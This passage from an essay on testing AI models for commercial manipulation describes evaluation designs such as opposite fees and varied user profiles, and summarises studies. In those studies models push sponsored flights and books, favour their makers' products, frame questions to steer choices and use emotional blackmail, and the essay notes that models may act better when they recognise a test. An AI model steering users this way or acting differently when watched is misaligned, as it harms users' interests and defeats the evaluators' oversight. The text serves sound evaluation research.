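The fee would therefore change the decision of about one person in eight. An evaluator without the forecasts couldn't calculate this share, but could still see the change in emphasis.

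Comparing two opposite fees is better than comparing a fee with no fee. Any mention of money might make a model more cautious or lead it to write more about pay, but two equal fees should have much the same effect on both. Opposite fees also avoid a problem that *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes. A neutral baseline is hard to define, and commercial slant is hard to tell from a model's ordinary bias, because both work through emphasis and omission. With opposite fees, the evaluator only has to decide whether the answers to Mara differ with the fee, not how a neutral assistant would have answered her.

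For the same reason, the test can't detect a preference that stays the same under every set of instructions. If the assistant opened with the salary nine times in ten no matter who paid, it might have learned to give careers more weight. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) found such a preference, one that appears without any mention of a fee. When they asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products, the models placed their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified. They could show this because the benchmarks gave them an independent standard, and no such standard exists for how much a salary should count against an ageing father.

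### Changing what the assistant knows about the user

An evaluator can also vary the information the assistant gets about Mara, as long as that information concerns only how she responds to an answer and not which facts matter to her.

Suppose that in one version of her history she tends to go with whatever she reads first, and in the other with whatever she reads last. The evaluator tests each version with and without a fee for getting her to accept, and counts how often the reply mentions the salary before her father. These numbers are also invented.

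| | Swayed by what she reads first | Swayed by what she reads last |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | 52% | 50% |
| Fee if she accepts | 70% | 35% |

The extra line hardly changes the order unless there is a fee from the new employer. With the fee, the assistant puts the salary first when Mara follows first impressions and last when she follows last ones. An innocent explanation is hard to find, because a fee might lead a model to discuss pay but wouldn't lead it to save pay for the end only when she is swayed by endings. A helpful assistant might use the same line to warn Mara about the order, or give her a plain table.

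### The closest existing experiments

Researchers have varied both stakes and information about users, mostly in tests on shopping and travel. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from sponsoring airlines. They asked the models to prioritize these airlines, which they picked at random in each trial so a model's opinion of a particular airline couldn't explain the results. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

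A second experiment is closer to Mara's case because it examined how the models described the options. A user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But when Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a sponsored alternative, it described that flight more favourably than the requested one about 95% of the time. Because the sponsors were random, an honest assistant should have favoured the sponsored flight at most half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, though it usually failed to mention that the flight was sponsored.

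Wu and colleagues also varied the commission from 1% to 20%, and most models responded to it less consistently than to the user's finances. The models may therefore have been following the company's request more than trying to earn the company money. A test of the assistant's own reasons shouldn't include such a request.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and added a short line to the user's message. When the line asked for a comparison, GPT-4o's rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 45% to zero. This suggests that a plain table can help, although a table can also leave things out.

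In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book using a search engine or one of five leading models. A fifth of the books, selected at random, were sponsored. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, with their original descriptions, 27% of people chose one, compared with 22% using the search engine. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61% chose one. Position alone therefore had a much smaller effect here than in Mara's example.

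The models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They praised it and tailored the pitch to the reader, but warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted success. The models often exaggerated but rarely made things up. Only 22% of the people who talked to the promoting chatbot noticed any bias. As a group, these people were about as willing as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, so a check on later approval would have found nothing wrong.

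An assistant can also steer people by what it asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), a sponsor could affect only the question that an assistant asked a simulated shopper. A separate model that didn't know about the sponsor then made the recommendation. For example, two pairs of headphones might differ in comfort and one other feature, and the assistant would ask whether comfort or battery life mattered more. Mentioning the platform's interest while telling the assistant to stay helpful had no effect. Explicitly telling it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's raised the sponsor's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%.

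A judge model then examined 20 of these slanted conversations. It rated every recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said, although five left the shopper clearly worse off. But when asked whether the question had covered the main trade-off, it answered no in all 20 cases. A judge can therefore detect a one-sided selection if it has the full set of facts, as it did here with two products and three features.

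In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical requests from 32 invented users and varied the models' access to each user's profile and emails. Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The difference was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight. Blocking the financial information nearly eliminated the difference. A wealthier traveller may well want a better seat, so the difference alone isn't evidence of bad advice, but some models still recommended more expensive options to wealthier users who asked for the cheapest one. The experiment gave the models nothing to gain, so it shows that personal information changed their advice, but not what purpose the change served.

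Wu and colleagues gave models both a stake in the user's choice and information about the user. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of well-off users and 49% of poorer ones, but wealth also affects which flight suits someone. None of these experiments gave a model a stake together with information relevant only to how a user can be swayed.

In *CogManip*, Yue and colleagues ran something close to the test with opposite stakes by changing the goals of two models. Instructions to push for a particular outcome, or to keep the user talking or dependent, increased DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence, and instructions to respect the user's autonomy reduced them. Neither kind of instruction made much difference to how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4. But the judge scored tactics, so the scores would not have shown a switch from opening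 with Mara's father to opening with the salary.

### Where these tests can fail

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and instructions that mention a fee for one woman's career decision look a lot like a test. Models can be very sensitive to such cues. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction about whose interests to serve, Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended far fewer sponsored flights, even if the instruction was to serve only the company. Perhaps the instruction drew its attention to the conflict of interest. An evaluator could make the fee less conspicuous by placing it in a long business document, but then a model could pass the test because it overlooked the fee.

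Simulated users are another source of error. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of replies in which the judge found tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the instructions called for them, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when they didn't. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated users behave differently in conversation. They also note that they could prompt a model more aggressively when no real person would read its replies, so the users may not account for the whole difference. A test that compares only the assistant's first answer to Mara avoids this problem because nobody has to play her, but it can't detect steering that develops over a long conversation.

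Outsiders can send questions to a deployed assistant, but they usually can't change its background instructions or see who is paying its developer, so they would need the developer's cooperation to vary the stake.

Evaluation is hardest when the assistant predicts users better than its evaluators do. They can't calculate its conditional forecasts, so they don't know which features of an answer affect Mara. They might count openings while the assistant steers her with its choice of examples. One remedy is to remove any mention of the fee from the answers and have another model predict who was paying. With 400 answers, half written under each fee, random guessing would get about 200 right, with a standard deviation of 10. If the model got 240 right, something in the answers would depend on the fee, even if nobody could identify it.

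The evaluators would still not know whether that difference affects anyone's decision. They could show the answers to other people and see what they choose, but answers written to sway Mara may not sway strangers. If half the strangers follow what they read first and half follow what they read last, putting the salary first will have no effect on average. The evaluators would have to recruit people who respond as Mara does, and only the assistant can make the forecasts needed to identify them.
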